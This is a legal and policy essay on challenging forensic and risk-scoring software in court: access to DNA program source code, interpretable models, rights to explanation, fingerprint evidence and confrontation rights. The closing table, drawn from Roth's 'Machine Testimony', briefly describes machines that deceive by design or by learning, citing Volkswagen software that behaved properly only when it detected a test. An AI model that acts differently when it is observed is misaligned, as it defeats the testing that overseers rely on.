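The Pickett judges accepted that the code was a trade secret and looked for a safe way to disclose it. Rebecca Wexler, a law professor, goes further in "Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets", a 2018 article in the *Stanford Law Review*. She argues that courts should not recognize a trade-secret privilege in criminal cases at all. Such a privilege lets a party withhold relevant evidence because it is commercially secret.

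Wexler reasoned that trade-secret law protects businesses from competitors, and a defendant contesting a charge is not a competitor. A protective order already forbids experts to leak the code, so a privilege adds protection only when it keeps the evidence from the defense itself. The privilege also encourages companies to claim too much, since outsiders cannot easily check whether a secret deserves protection. Wexler found little historical basis for using it against an accused person, as a California appeals court did in 2015 when it reversed an order giving TrueAllele's code to a defendant named Martell Chubbs.

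The strongest comparison is with civil litigation, where companies suing each other over software often obtain each other's code under protective orders, even when they are direct competitors. It is hard to defend giving a defendant facing prison less access than a business rival.

Developers answer that the code takes too long to read, that disclosing it would endanger their business, and that reading it is useless. Perlin put TrueAllele's code at about 170,000 lines of dense mathematics. At ten lines an hour, a reader would need 17,000 hours, about eight and a half years of full-time work. He also said that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that a leaked secret could be sold to them. He told the reporter that people find problems by running test samples and examining the results, and compared this to drivers relying on tested brakes without seeing the brakes'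 code.

The danger to the business is the weakest of these objections. STRmix's makers let defense experts inspect their code under a confidentiality agreement, and STRmix is still TrueAllele's main competitor. The eight-year estimate assumes that a reviewer reads every line in order, but one with a working copy and a list of past bugs can go straight to the calculations that matter. The New Jersey court also used the estimate against the state, reasoning that if the code takes eight years to read, an offer to let an expert look at it with pen and paper is of little use.

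The objection about usefulness is harder to dismiss. Perlin's comparison overstates what testing can reveal, because a driver notices when the brakes fail, while a wrong likelihood ratio looks just like a right one. But the Attorney General argued that testing had found the errors in other DNA programs and that reading code had found none. If that were true, access to the code would add little to the access to the program that Cybergenetics already offers.

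### Access in practice

The value of an access order depends on its terms. In Pickett's case, the two sides negotiated for months over how an expert would view the code, and the company made some concessions along the way. The Superior Court of New Jersey's *Protective Order for Litigation Involving Trade Secrets*, which Arre signed after the appeal, falls between their positions:

| | The company's first offer | The defense's proposal | The order of March 1, 2021 |
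|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and copies | Handwritten notes only, which the expert must surrender | Notes, extracts and screenshots for the expert's report | No electronic copies, but limited paper extracts for reports and court filings |
| Supervision | A company representative and constant video recording | Not specified | The company may watch, but only to prevent copying |
| Running the code | No | The expert may use "necessary software" | Searchable code, with no express right to run it |
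| Penalty for a breach | An automatic $1,000,000 | Civil and criminal sanctions for willful violations | No automatic sum |

The order dropped the most intimidating terms. But Adams had said he needed to run the code, and the appeals court had agreed, so an order that granted only searchable text might have led to another dispute.

Clark Watson faced similar terms in Fairfax County, Virginia, where prosecutors accused him of robbing a gas station. TrueAllele had calculated that DNA on the clerk's shirt was 180 quadrillion times more likely to have come from him than from another African American. Cybergenetics' standard agreement required a $15,000 payment, $1 million in liability insurance and a trip to Pittsburgh. Watson's public defender, Bryan Kennedy, estimated that complying would cost $50,000 or more and feared that the agreement might stop his expert from testifying. The company later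 said it was open to waiving fees. A judge ordered the company to produce the code, and Kennedy, who has no training in programming, was the first person on the defense side to see it, on an iPad.

A federal judge in Pittsburgh ordered access to Cybergenetics' code three weeks after the Pickett ruling. Prosecutors had charged Lafon Ellis over a handgun that police found in a car. According to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021), Cybergenetics reported that the DNA mixture on the gun was 21.4 trillion times more probable if Ellis had contributed to it. The company told the court it was unwilling to disclose the code, but attached terms it had accepted in the past. Judge Donetta Ambrose refused to cancel the subpoena in her *Memorandum Order* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, 2021). She found the DNA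 evidence central to the case and the Pickett court's analysis persuasive. She required a protective order but left the parties to agree on the place and manner of the inspection, which the parties in Pickett had failed to do.

Such orders remain rare. *TrueAllele Source Code*, Cybergenetics' own list of rulings, covers 24 state cases up to February 2026. The defense ended up with an order for the code in only two of them, Pickett's and Watson's. The list omits Ellis's case, which was federal.

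### Independent verification and validation

Some computer scientists think an inspection by one defendant's expert would be too little, even on generous terms. In a declaration for Ellis, Heimdahl and Matthews (2020) used the same average rate of software errors that Anderson's defense later cited. At that rate, TrueAllele would have about 1,000 flaws. An average cannot show that any of them affects a likelihood ratio, but Heimdahl and Matthews argued that flaws were likely to go unnoticed because users are unlikely to recognize a failure, they have little incentive to report one, and nobody outside the company had thoroughly reviewed the program.

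Their remedy is independent verification and validation, in which people independent of the developer check that the software does what it should and was built correctly. An engineering standard for this work, IEEE 1012, sets four levels of rigor based on how much harm a failure could do, and the more dangerous the software, the more independent the examiners must be. They begin with the requirements, a written statement of what the program must do, and check that the design, code and tests all follow from it. An expert who examines the finished code for a trial may find a bug, but without such a statement cannot easily tell whether a strange result is a mistake or a deliberate choice.

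Independent examination also has practical advantages over challenging the program in each case. It can happen before anyone uses the program on a suspect, and one examination can serve every later defendant. But an examiner paid by the developer has less motive to find fault than the accused. The two kinds of review therefore guard against different failures, and a supporter of access can want both without contradiction.

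No general rule requires forensic laboratories to use software that has passed such an examination. The standard is not legally binding by itself, although some regulators in other industries have made it compulsory. The 2016 PCAST report recommended independent evaluation of whether DNA software correctly implements its methods. The guidelines that US forensic laboratories follow call for testing the software but do not require a review of its code.

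### State v. Caneiro

In another New Jersey case, the Superior Court's *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), the defense did get access. Prosecutors had charged Caneiro with murdering four members of a family in Colts Neck and setting fires. They relied on two versions of STRmix. Bode Technology, a private laboratory, had used one on thirteen items, and the state police had used a later one on two samples. New Jersey had by then replaced the Frye test in criminal cases with one close to Daubert. Judge Marc Lemieux admitted the evidence on March 6, 2025, after twelve days of testimony and argument and more than 180 exhibits.

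The parties agreed on a protective order in August 2022, and Caneiro's lawyer estimated that the review would take one day. Adams had three days, November 1 to 3. He expected a version of STRmix that he could run while viewing the code, but he could not build a working copy. He asked for documents and received them the same day, then found that he also needed a license file. Since he never got the program running, he could not confirm that the code he was shown was the version used in the case. He and the developers disagreed about whether he had asked for further help. Lemieux found that he had not, and that the developers learned of the problem only from Adams's report, dated almost nine months later.

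A second expert, Paul Martin, inspected the later version in May 2024. He also ran into difficulties, but he contacted the developers, who solved them.

The defense's main argument, which did not depend on either review, was that STRmix is a "safety critical system", one whose failure could do catastrophic harm, and that such software can never be reliable without independent verification and validation. Mats Heimdahl, who had not tried the program, objected that its developers wrote the requirements document after building it, so the document described what STRmix did and could not have guided its design. Adams placed STRmix in the highest risk category of the IEEE standard and its examiners in the lowest category of independence. He conceded that it came closer to the standard than any competing program, but would not give it credit for partial compliance. On this view, a few days with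 the code could not replace independent verification and validation, however well the visit went.

Lemieux was unpersuaded. He wrote that the defense's computer scientists had called a comprehensive review essential, but none had completed one for the hearing. They had looked at the supporting documents, "called it lacking, and gone no further". He gave Heimdahl and Adams minimal weight. Adams could point to departures from normal engineering practice but could not name a specific fault in the code.

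Heimdahl had also based some of his earlier claims about coding errors on newspaper reports, and cross-examination showed that his account of them was inaccurate. One claim concerned an error in STRmix that the Pickett judges had also cited. STRmix (2021) had already replied that laboratory analysts found the error and that it changed the affected results only slightly. This weakens one of the examples behind the Pickett ruling, but the more basic point, that a program can depart from its published method, doesn't depend on it.

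### Access as a remedy

Caneiro's case shows that an expert with permission to look at code may still be unable to examine it properly. The expert also needs a working copy, proof that it is the right version, and someone at the company who must answer questions. A court can order all of this in advance and could require the expert to report problems within days. Martin's experience suggests that such help makes a difference. Adams's failed visit is therefore better evidence about how to arrange an inspection than about whether inspection works.

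It is also weak evidence that STRmix's code is sound. The state argued that the defense reviews had revealed no errors, but that is reassuring only to the extent that the reviews would have found errors if there were any. A three-day visit in which the expert never ran the program would have missed most faults. Lemieux recognized that the state had to prove reliability even if the defense proved nothing, and the state did so mainly with laboratory tests, publications and witnesses who had developed or used STRmix. The decision rested on the test record and the signers, as did the later decision in Anderson's appeal.

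Opening the code can strengthen a signer's position. While the code is secret, the defense can say that nobody outside the company has examined it. Once an expert has examined it and reported no specific fault, the prosecution can cite that against the defense, and a jury will care little whether the expert had three days or three months. Developers who are confident in their software therefore have a good reason to give the defense generous access.

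The secrecy of the inspections does more lasting damage to the remedy. Adams had reviewed STRmix in earlier cases and suggested that he knew of serious flaws, but said that confidentiality agreements barred him from describing them. Lemieux could not give much weight to hints that nobody could check. Yet if experts cannot disclose what they found, each defendant must pay for a new inspection and the courts learn little from earlier ones. A protective order could allow an expert to report a fault to other courts, or to an independent examiner, without publishing the code.

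This kind of inspection requires something to compare the program with. An expert can compare a DNA program's code with the statistical model that its developers published, and show that a particular line departs from it. A neural network's weights follow no published specification, so even an opponent with full access could not point to a particular weight and show that it was a mistake. The opponent could still run new tests, examine the training data and confirm which version produced the evidence, all of which a secretive developer might resist.

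## The case that the system must give its own reasons

People who hold the third position want the system to supply its own reasons, in a form that the affected person can follow and dispute. Someone who gets a bad result may want to know which facts counted against them, because one of those facts could be wrong. An expert who reads the program's code may find that it departs from its design, and a signer can report how often the program has been right, but the affected person may have no complaint about the design or the test record.

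The reasons must also be faithful, meaning they match what produced the output. A language model can write plausible reasons on request, but they may not be faithful. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks the answer is to build models that need no separate explanation.

### Interpretable models

An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, contrasts such models with the common practice of training a second, simpler model to imitate a complex one and using the imitation as the explanation. Rudin objects that the imitation can never be completely faithful, because a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. If the copy agrees with the original 90% of the time, its explanation is wrong for one person in ten, and those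 people have no way of knowing it.

A simple model built to explain an opaque one may reach the same result from different facts. American courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replied that COMPAS might not use race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, and COMPAS did not seem to follow the straight-line formula that ProPublica had assumed. A defendant who relied on ProPublica's model might have challenged the score for using race when it did not.

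Rudin's alternative to COMPAS is a list of three rules:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.

For everyone else, the model predicts no arrest. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by searching for the list with the lowest value of

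share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three rules had about the same rates of true and false positives as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. However, COMPAS is a slightly awkward example for this argument because, according to Rudin, experts designed it by hand and it would be interpretable if its owner published it. A court could therefore solve much of the problem by ordering disclosure, as the New Jersey judges did in Pickett's case.

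Rudin and the law professor Brandon Garrett make a legal version of the argument in *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024). They argue that the government should have to justify using AI in criminal cases when lawyers, judges and jurors cannot fully understand it. Criminal justice data contains many errors and may reflect racial and economic disparities, and Garrett and Rudin think judges cannot detect such faults in a system they cannot read. They also deny that understandable systems would be less accurate, and argue that black boxes perform "predictably worse" in settings like the criminal system.

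### A score that a defendant can check

*Learning Optimized Risk Scores* contains a good example of what a readable model offers a defendant. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) presents a points table for predicting whether a prisoner will be arrested within three years of release. An algorithm chose the rows and the points, but anyone can add them up on paper. Rudin's article gives the risk for each total, which follows the formula

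risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

Suppose that a 30-year-old man has four prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, and that a clerk enters one of the four twice:

| Item | Points available | Correct record | Record with the duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | +1 | 0 | 0 |
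| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Aged 40 or older at release | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **1** | **2** |
| **Predicted risk of arrest** | | **50.0%** | **73.1%** |

The man can see that he was given a point for five arrests, knows that he has had four, and can ask for the record. A validation study or code review would not have revealed the duplicate arrest entry, and a signer could still have honestly vouched for the program.

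Such mistakes are probably more common in longer questionnaires. Rudin notes that if people mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain an error. If each survey has 130 entries and errors are independent, about 73% of surveys will contain at least one. The points table needs only three facts (the number of arrests, whether any was under a local ordinance, and age), so at the same error rate only about 3% of completed tables would contain a mistake.

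The man would have found the duplicate in a copy of the data entered about him, whatever the model, so a defender of COMPAS could argue that he needed nothing more. But with 130 entries, he would not know which ones mattered. The table shows him that a fifth arrest raises his risk by 23 percentage points and a sixth adds nothing. It also shows a judge what the score leaves out. The COMPAS score does not depend on how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

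The table is less useful to a man who really has five arrests but thinks the police had no good reason for one of them. He can see that the arrest counted one point against him, but the only justification for the point is that it fitted past data.

### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Rudin's claim about accuracy is most convincing for data that already consists of meaningful facts, such as ages and prior arrests. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, she found that algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped the team correct the data and discard false assumptions, which improved accuracy much more.

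Interpretable models are harder to build for images, sound and ordinary text. No one has written a short list of rules that can recognize a face, since a single pixel means almost nothing by itself. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, although she thinks designers can build some interpretability into such models without losing accuracy. Garrett and Rudin's claim is therefore well supported for recidivism scores but much weaker for facial recognition, which they include in the same argument. DNA software is somewhere between the two. A strict right to a glass box might exclude it even if the developer published everything, because hardly any juror could follow the calculation.

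There can also be many readable models that are about equally accurate but disagree about individuals. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes a method that starts with the most accurate points table an algorithm can find, searches for others that are nearly as accurate, and measures how consistently the tables classify the same person. If they often disagree, a defendant's result depends partly on which table the authorities happened to choose.

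Two tables in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) show how different the reasons can be. The table for Broward County gives a point each for being 31 or younger, having at least four prior misdemeanor charges, and having any charge in the last three years. The table for Kentucky considers only prior arrests, with a point each for having at least two, at least three and at least five. A 45-year-old with five old arrests and few misdemeanor charges would get the maximum of three points in Kentucky and none in Broward. The two populations may differ, so this doesn't prove that the choice was arbitrary. For some of the Kentucky predictions, the algorithm also produced the same table every time the researchers trained it on a different part of the data. But a person who knows how a table works can still reasonably ask why the authorities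 used it.

### A right to explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people are entitled to an answer to that sort of question. On her account, something is a right if it protects an important and widely shared interest from a threat, does so better than the alternatives would, and imposes only a tolerable burden. The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", the ability to influence the rules that govern one's life, plan around them, and challenge mistakes. This ability matters most when people deal with institutions they cannot realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and lenders.

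Vredenburgh considers whether evidence of wrongdoing would be enough without an explanation. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013, took personality tests, and was rejected each time. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, recognized possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family, and a score alone does not tell them what to object to. They need to know the rule behind the decision and why the employer thinks it is a good one.

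Vredenburgh settles for a general description of the rules, with free experts to help people use it, rather than an account of each output. Detailed explanations are expensive and hard to understand, and simple ones may leave out what mattered. For example, an Australian welfare program looked for overpayments by assuming that people earned their income evenly over the year, so it sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once the public knew the method, people could contest their notices without an individual explanation. A general description was enough there because the rule itself was wrong, but it would not have revealed that a clerk had entered one man's arrest twice.

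Vredenburgh also allows institutions to explain some complex algorithms through simpler approximations, which Rudin considers unreliable. Vredenburgh is stricter where a decision imposes serious harm, and would forbid opaque procedures that prevent people from understanding how to comply with the rules. Other philosophers reject most of this. *No right to an explanation*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, argues that people usually have no right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision.

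### An automated credit score in Vienna

European Union law already includes a right of this kind. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known in court as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, had found her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain facts about her equal weight. It also sent her a score that, according to a Vienna court, showed very good credit.

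An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had not explained the decision properly. The company disclosed nothing more, and the Vienna authorities refused to enforce the ruling. CK sued again, and the new court asked for guidance from the Court of Justice of the European Union, which answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on February 27, 2025.

The Court held that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, even if the system is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is sufficient. For a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the assessment it sold differed from the score it sent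 CK.

The ruling gives customers an explanation, which is more useful to them than source code that few of them could read. But it gives them little means of checking what the company tells them. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had recommended that CK receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months on either side of hers, so she could test whether the explanation was true. The Court of Justice did not require all of that. If Dun & Bradstreet told her that a different address would have given her a good score, she would mostly have to take its word.

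A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or to a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. The Court rejected an Austrian law that generally barred access whenever a trade secret was at risk, because a country may not decide the outcome of that weighing in advance. In Pickett's case, the protective order let the defense's expert see the secret material. Under the European procedure, a judge may be the only outsider who sees it, and a judge lacks the expert's training and the customer's motive to find a mistake.

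The GDPR provision covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects, so it would not help a defendant whose jury weighed a DNA result with other evidence. It might also give companies a reason to have an employee approve every score. The employee's vouching would then replace an explanation, unless courts examined whether the employee did more than sign.

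### Human experts are opaque too

Critics reply that people who demand reasons from machines do not get real ones from humans either. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) points out that a loan officer may be swayed in the first few seconds by an applicant's clothes and then sincerely give a financial reason. People often misjudge their own motives and invent explanations afterwards. The officer's brain is largely a black box, yet banks and courts accept a few sentences from the officer as a reason.

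Zerilli and colleagues think human reasons are still useful despite this. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behavior through physics, through the design of a mechanism, and through beliefs and desires. If Mary stays home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, that reason explains her behavior well, and a report on her neurons would not improve the explanation. They want the same kind of explanation from machines, such as the main factors in a decision and what would have changed it, and they support a right to explanation in this sense. But they worry that a stricter rule, under which regulators would prefer a simple model even if it made worse decisions, would keep deep learning out of the fields that could benefit most.

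Other researchers found that people overestimate how well they understand human decision-makers, and argued that demanding more transparency from more accurate algorithms could harm society. The Psychologist, a magazine that reported their work, sensibly remarked that the greater accuracy needs evidence in each field.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard of expecting fuller explanations of algorithms than of people. Their first example is the Boeing 737 Max that crashed in 2018, killing 189 people. Saying that its control software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down leaves out the important fact that the design relied heavily on a single sensor, which failed. Engineers can find and change such a design, but nobody can do the same with a human brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh think people should normally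 explain what they build more fully than they can explain one another, because they are responsible for what they build.

Their second argument concerns networks whose internal features correspond to nothing a person would recognize. A network that identifies dogs might rely on a quantity such as

x₁⁷ × (1 / x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

where each x is the color value of a pixel. Nobody can translate this into a belief about dogs. A simpler model might offer an approximate translation, but without access to the network's real reasons, nobody could tell whether the translation was faithful.

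This second argument weakens Zerilli and colleagues' position more, because the modest explanations they want may be unavailable or false. The aircraft example supports inspection, since investigators needed the design rather than an explanation from the software. Günther and Kasirzadeh also say that people can still explain an unreadable network by its design, but a defendant who learns how many layers a network has still doesn't know why it picked out his face.

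### Fingerprint examiners

Fingerprint examiners are a good test of the comparison with human experts. An examiner analyzes a print from a crime scene, compares it with a suspect's, and decides whether they have the same source. A second examiner then checks the conclusion. Examiners can point to the ridges they relied on, but they have no uniform rule for how much similarity is enough, so they cannot fully explain their final judgment.

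Researchers therefore assess examiners much as they would assess an opaque program, by counting their mistakes on prints whose true sources are known. Citing two such "black-box" studies, the 2016 PCAST report warned that false matches could be as frequent as one in 306 according to one study, or one in 18 according to the other. The report still called fingerprint analysis "a foundationally valid subjective methodology", but said that jurors would probably expect fewer errors.

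American courts had accepted the method long before these studies existed, with New Jersey precedents going back to 1914. French Lee challenged the evidence that he had twice burglarized a restaurant in Moorestown in September 2018. Police had found one print on a pizza oven and four on a cash register. A computer search listed Lee as a possible match, and Lieutenant Michael Wiltsey of the county prosecutor's office concluded that all five prints were his. Ankney reports in *New Jersey Supreme Court Orders Plenary Hearing Before Special Adjudicator* that nothing else connected Lee to the burglaries. The trial judge admitted the prints without a hearing, citing the method's long acceptance, and a jury convicted Lee.

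Prosecutors defended that decision on appeal in the State of New Jersey's *State's Combined Response to Amicus Briefs* (2026), which argued that the courts' consensus and the method's strong record made a costly hearing unnecessary. The New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *State v. French G. Lee* (2026), decided on June 29. Chief Justice Stuart Rabner wrote that the trial judge should have examined the method's reliability. The federal rulings the state relied on all predated the PCAST report, so those judges could not have considered its error rates.

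The court ordered a full hearing and recalled a retired judge, Carmen Messano, to conduct it. The hearing will take place between September 2026 and March 2027. Messano must decide whether the evidence against Lee meets the state's current standard for experts and, if it does, whether courts should limit how examiners present such evidence. The justices took no position on the outcome and left the conviction in place for now.

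The New Jersey order weakens the argument that courts should accept opaque machines because they accept opaque people. Courts had accepted fingerprint examiners largely out of habit, and they can end a double standard by demanding more of the people. But the justices asked for evidence of reliability, not for an explanation of how examiners think. If courts treated machines the same way, they would ask for rigorous tests but might never ask the machines to give reasons.

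Even with an error rate, Lee would not know whether Wiltsey was wrong about the print on the pizza oven. To find out, Lee's lawyers would need another examiner to look at the same ridges and say which did not match. Wiltsey can mark the ridges he relied on, even if he cannot say how he weighed them. When a neural network matches two faces, the defense can examine the same photographs but may have no way to learn which features the network relied on.

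## Whether questioning a human can replace questioning a machine

French Lee's lawyers can at least put Wiltsey under oath and ask which ridges he relied on. The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives an accused person the right to question the witnesses against them, and the Supreme Court has strictly applied this right to forensic laboratory workers. If an analyst reports that a powder is cocaine, the prosecution normally has to bring that analyst to court. If an instrument or a program produces the result, many courts let another witness present it, because a machine is not a person making a statement. A defendant may therefore have fewer people to question about a machine's result than about an analyst's, even when the machine is harder to understand.

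### The absent analyst

Since *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors generally cannot use a testimonial statement by someone who does not appear at trial, unless that person is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to question them. A statement is testimonial if its main purpose is to establish facts for a criminal case. The rule covers only hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered as true, and has no exception for statements a judge finds reliable. Justice Antonin Scalia compared such an exception to denying a jury trial to defendants who are obviously guilty. A good test record, which was enough to get TrueAllele's number admitted in the Anderson case, would therefore not excuse an absent human witness.

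*Smith v. Arizona and So Many Unanswered Questions*, by the law professor Denning, traces how the Court applied this rule to laboratories. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors used analysts' sworn certificates to prove that a substance was cocaine, and none of the analysts testified. The Court held that analysts are witnesses like any others and that the defendant had a right to question them.

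In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the analyst who had measured the alcohol in Donald Bullcoming's blood was on unpaid leave, so the prosecution had a colleague testify about the report. The colleague was a surrogate witness, one who presents the findings of an analyst who does not testify, and he had taken no part in the test and had no independent opinion about the result. New Mexico's highest court had allowed this because it thought the real accuser was the gas chromatograph, an instrument that separates and measures the chemicals in a sample, and that the analyst had only copied down the reading. The US Supreme Court disagreed. The analyst had also certified that the sample arrived with its seal unbroken, that the sample number matched the report, and that he had followed a precise protocol, and his colleague could not answer questions about any of this.

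*Smith v. Arizona* (2024) largely ended the hope prosecutors still had after *Bullcoming* that a surrogate with an independent opinion would be acceptable. A scientist named Rast had tested drugs that police seized from Jason Smith, but another scientist, Longoni, testified in her place. A prosecutor asked Longoni whether Rast had run a blank test to rule out contamination, and he replied, "According to the notes, yes." He then gave his own opinion that one item was marijuana. The Supreme Court reasoned that his opinion had value only if Rast's notes were true, so he was in effect presenting the notes to the jury as true. The justices left the Arizona courts to decide whether the notes were testimonial.

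Longoni was a qualified signer who knew the laboratory well. The Court said he could have described the laboratory's usual procedures, or answered a hypothetical question that assumed facts the prosecution would prove separately. But he could not use Rast's notes to vouch for what she had done on the day of the test.

The ruling also threatens expert opinions based on inadmissible material, which Rule 703 often allows. Furman (2026) writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that, in a survey of lower-court cases, most courts read *Smith* as forbidding an expert even to rely on an absent analyst's testimonial report. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee, which drafts the federal evidence rules. The committee did not change Rule 703 because it expects the Supreme Court to settle the question.

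### When a machine produces the result

None of this helps a defendant who wants to question someone about the machine itself. The confrontation right restricts only hearsay, and under the federal rules only a person's assertion can be hearsay. A machine's output is not a person's assertion, so a witness can repeat it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted in a separate opinion in *Bullcoming* that the prosecution had not offered a machine's printout alone. The Court has never decided how the confrontation right would apply if it did.

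State courts have filled this gap in the law. North Carolina's highest court held in 2013 that an expert could disclose raw data from a machine. In *State v. Lester* (2025), it held that data from an automatic process is neither hearsay nor testimonial. In 2024, an Arizona appeals court let a detective reconstruct a car crash with data from the car's event recorder, even though the technician who downloaded the data did not testify.

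This seems sensible for phone records like those in *Lester*. The phone company's computers log millions of calls for reasons unrelated to any trial, and nobody could usefully question the computer about any of them. But a defendant may still have someone to question about a machine's result, because people prepare what goes into the machine, maintain it and decide how it turns a measurement into a number. A dishonest or careless choice at any of these points can make the output wrong.

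Three North Carolina Court of Appeals decisions, issued within a month of one another, show how hard it is to separate the machine's contribution from the people's. In *State v. Wise* (June 3, 2026), a supervising analyst testified about toxicology tests that a colleague had run. The court allowed the testimony because the values came from the laboratory's instruments. It reasoned that they became a human interpretation only when someone reviewed and certified them, which the witness had done herself.

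Two weeks earlier, in *State v. Holt*, a different panel had ruled the other way on similar facts. The witness had reviewed a colleague's data, analyzed the chromatograph's output and done his own calculations, and he too arrived at a blood alcohol level of 0.15. But he had never seen the blood, and he admitted that he had not been able to check for clotting, fermentation, a leaking vial or an air bubble in the pipette, any of which could have affected the test. The court held that the defendant should have been able to question the person who could have checked for them.

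The third case, *State v. Phillips*, involved photographs of a woman's injuries. A nurse who had not taken them testified that they showed strangulation, and the court approved her testimony because she could examine the photographs herself. It added that drug and DNA tests are different because their accuracy depends on whether the absent analyst did the work properly. NC Criminal Law's *Considering Recent Confrontation Clause Cases from the Court of Appeals* (2026) concludes that the three rulings are arguably inconsistent and that their facts don't easily explain the differences. The state's highest court temporarily stayed *Holt* on June 8.

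*Wise* and *Holt* each describe part of the same result correctly. The chromatograph produced the number, and no technician chose it, but the instrument measures whatever is in the vial. Only people can connect the vial to the defendant and say what condition the blood was in. *Holt* therefore seems closer to the reasoning of *Smith*. If a surrogate cannot vouch for Rast's precautions with drugs, it is hard to see why one could vouch for another analyst's precautions with blood just because a machine took the final reading.

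Even *Holt* would give a defendant only part of what the defense wanted in the DNA cases. The only mistakes that worried the court were those made at the laboratory bench, but disputes over probabilistic genotyping are usually about the program's calculation. A defendant who used *Holt* in such a case might get to question the technician who handled the swab, but not anyone who could explain the number the program produced.

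### People v. Wakefield

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, faced this problem in *People v. Wakefield* (2022). Prosecutors had accused John Wakefield of strangling a man, and the DNA analysis program TrueAllele linked him to DNA mixtures from the scene. The program's creator, Mark Perlin, testified, but Wakefield did not get the source code. He argued that the code was in effect his accuser because the program had produced the likelihood ratios.

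An intermediate appeals court had taken this argument seriously in 2019. It considered the TrueAllele report testimonial, described the result as a product of both human and machine reasoning, and left open whether an AI system could one day count as the maker of a statement. But it decided that the maker here was Perlin. The Court of Appeals also found no violation, reasoning that a lawyer cannot cross-examine source code and that Wakefield had been able to cross-examine Perlin, who developed the program.

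Judge Jenny Rivera voted to uphold the conviction only because she thought the other evidence made the mistake of admitting TrueAllele's results harmless. She was not satisfied that the prosecution had shown the program was generally accepted, which is the test New York still uses, because too much of the support came from people with a stake in it.

Her objection was about the Frye test, but it also exposes a weakness in the majority's reasoning on confrontation. Wakefield's lawyer could ask Perlin whether the code contained a serious mistake, but had no independent way to challenge his answer.

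The majority still had a reasonable point. Perlin was a far better witness than Longoni because he knew first-hand what he was defending. He could explain why TrueAllele treats stutter as it does, which assumptions he had considered and rejected, and how much his company stood to gain. Those are among the most important questions about a statistical model, and access to the code would not answer all of them. He was less useful on whether the program had carried out his model correctly in Wakefield's case. He had not done the calculation himself and could only say that he trusted the software to have done it.

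*Wakefield* also leaves unclear who has to testify when the developer and the operator are different people. In the Michigan case about STRmix, a New Zealand civil servant created the program and a state analyst ran it. If the developer is the accuser, the analyst is a surrogate. If the analyst is the accuser, the defendant may question someone who can operate the program but cannot defend its design. With a neural network, even the developer might be unable to explain the output.

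### Machine testimony

Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks courts are wrong to treat these outputs as mere objects. In "Machine Testimony", a 2017 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, she argued that a jury often has to decide whether to believe a machine in much the same way that it decides whether to believe a person. Lawyers traditionally worry about four faults in human testimony. The witness may be lying, may be using words ambiguously, may have forgotten, or may have misperceived what happened. The oath and cross-examination help to expose these faults, and Roth identified similar ones in machines:

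| Fault in a person | Counterpart in a machine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | Falsehood by design, whether a person programmed it or the machine learned it | Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to control emissions properly only when they detected a test |
| Ambiguity | Inarticulateness, an output that leaves out what people need to interpret it | A program reports a "match" without giving the threshold for one |
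| Poor memory or misperception | Analytical error, caused by bad data, a faulty part or a false assumption | A breath tester has drifted out of calibration |

The comparison does not require a machine to have intentions. The Volkswagen software had none, but people who trusted its results were still deceived, and questioning the mechanic who plugged in the test equipment would not have exposed the trick.

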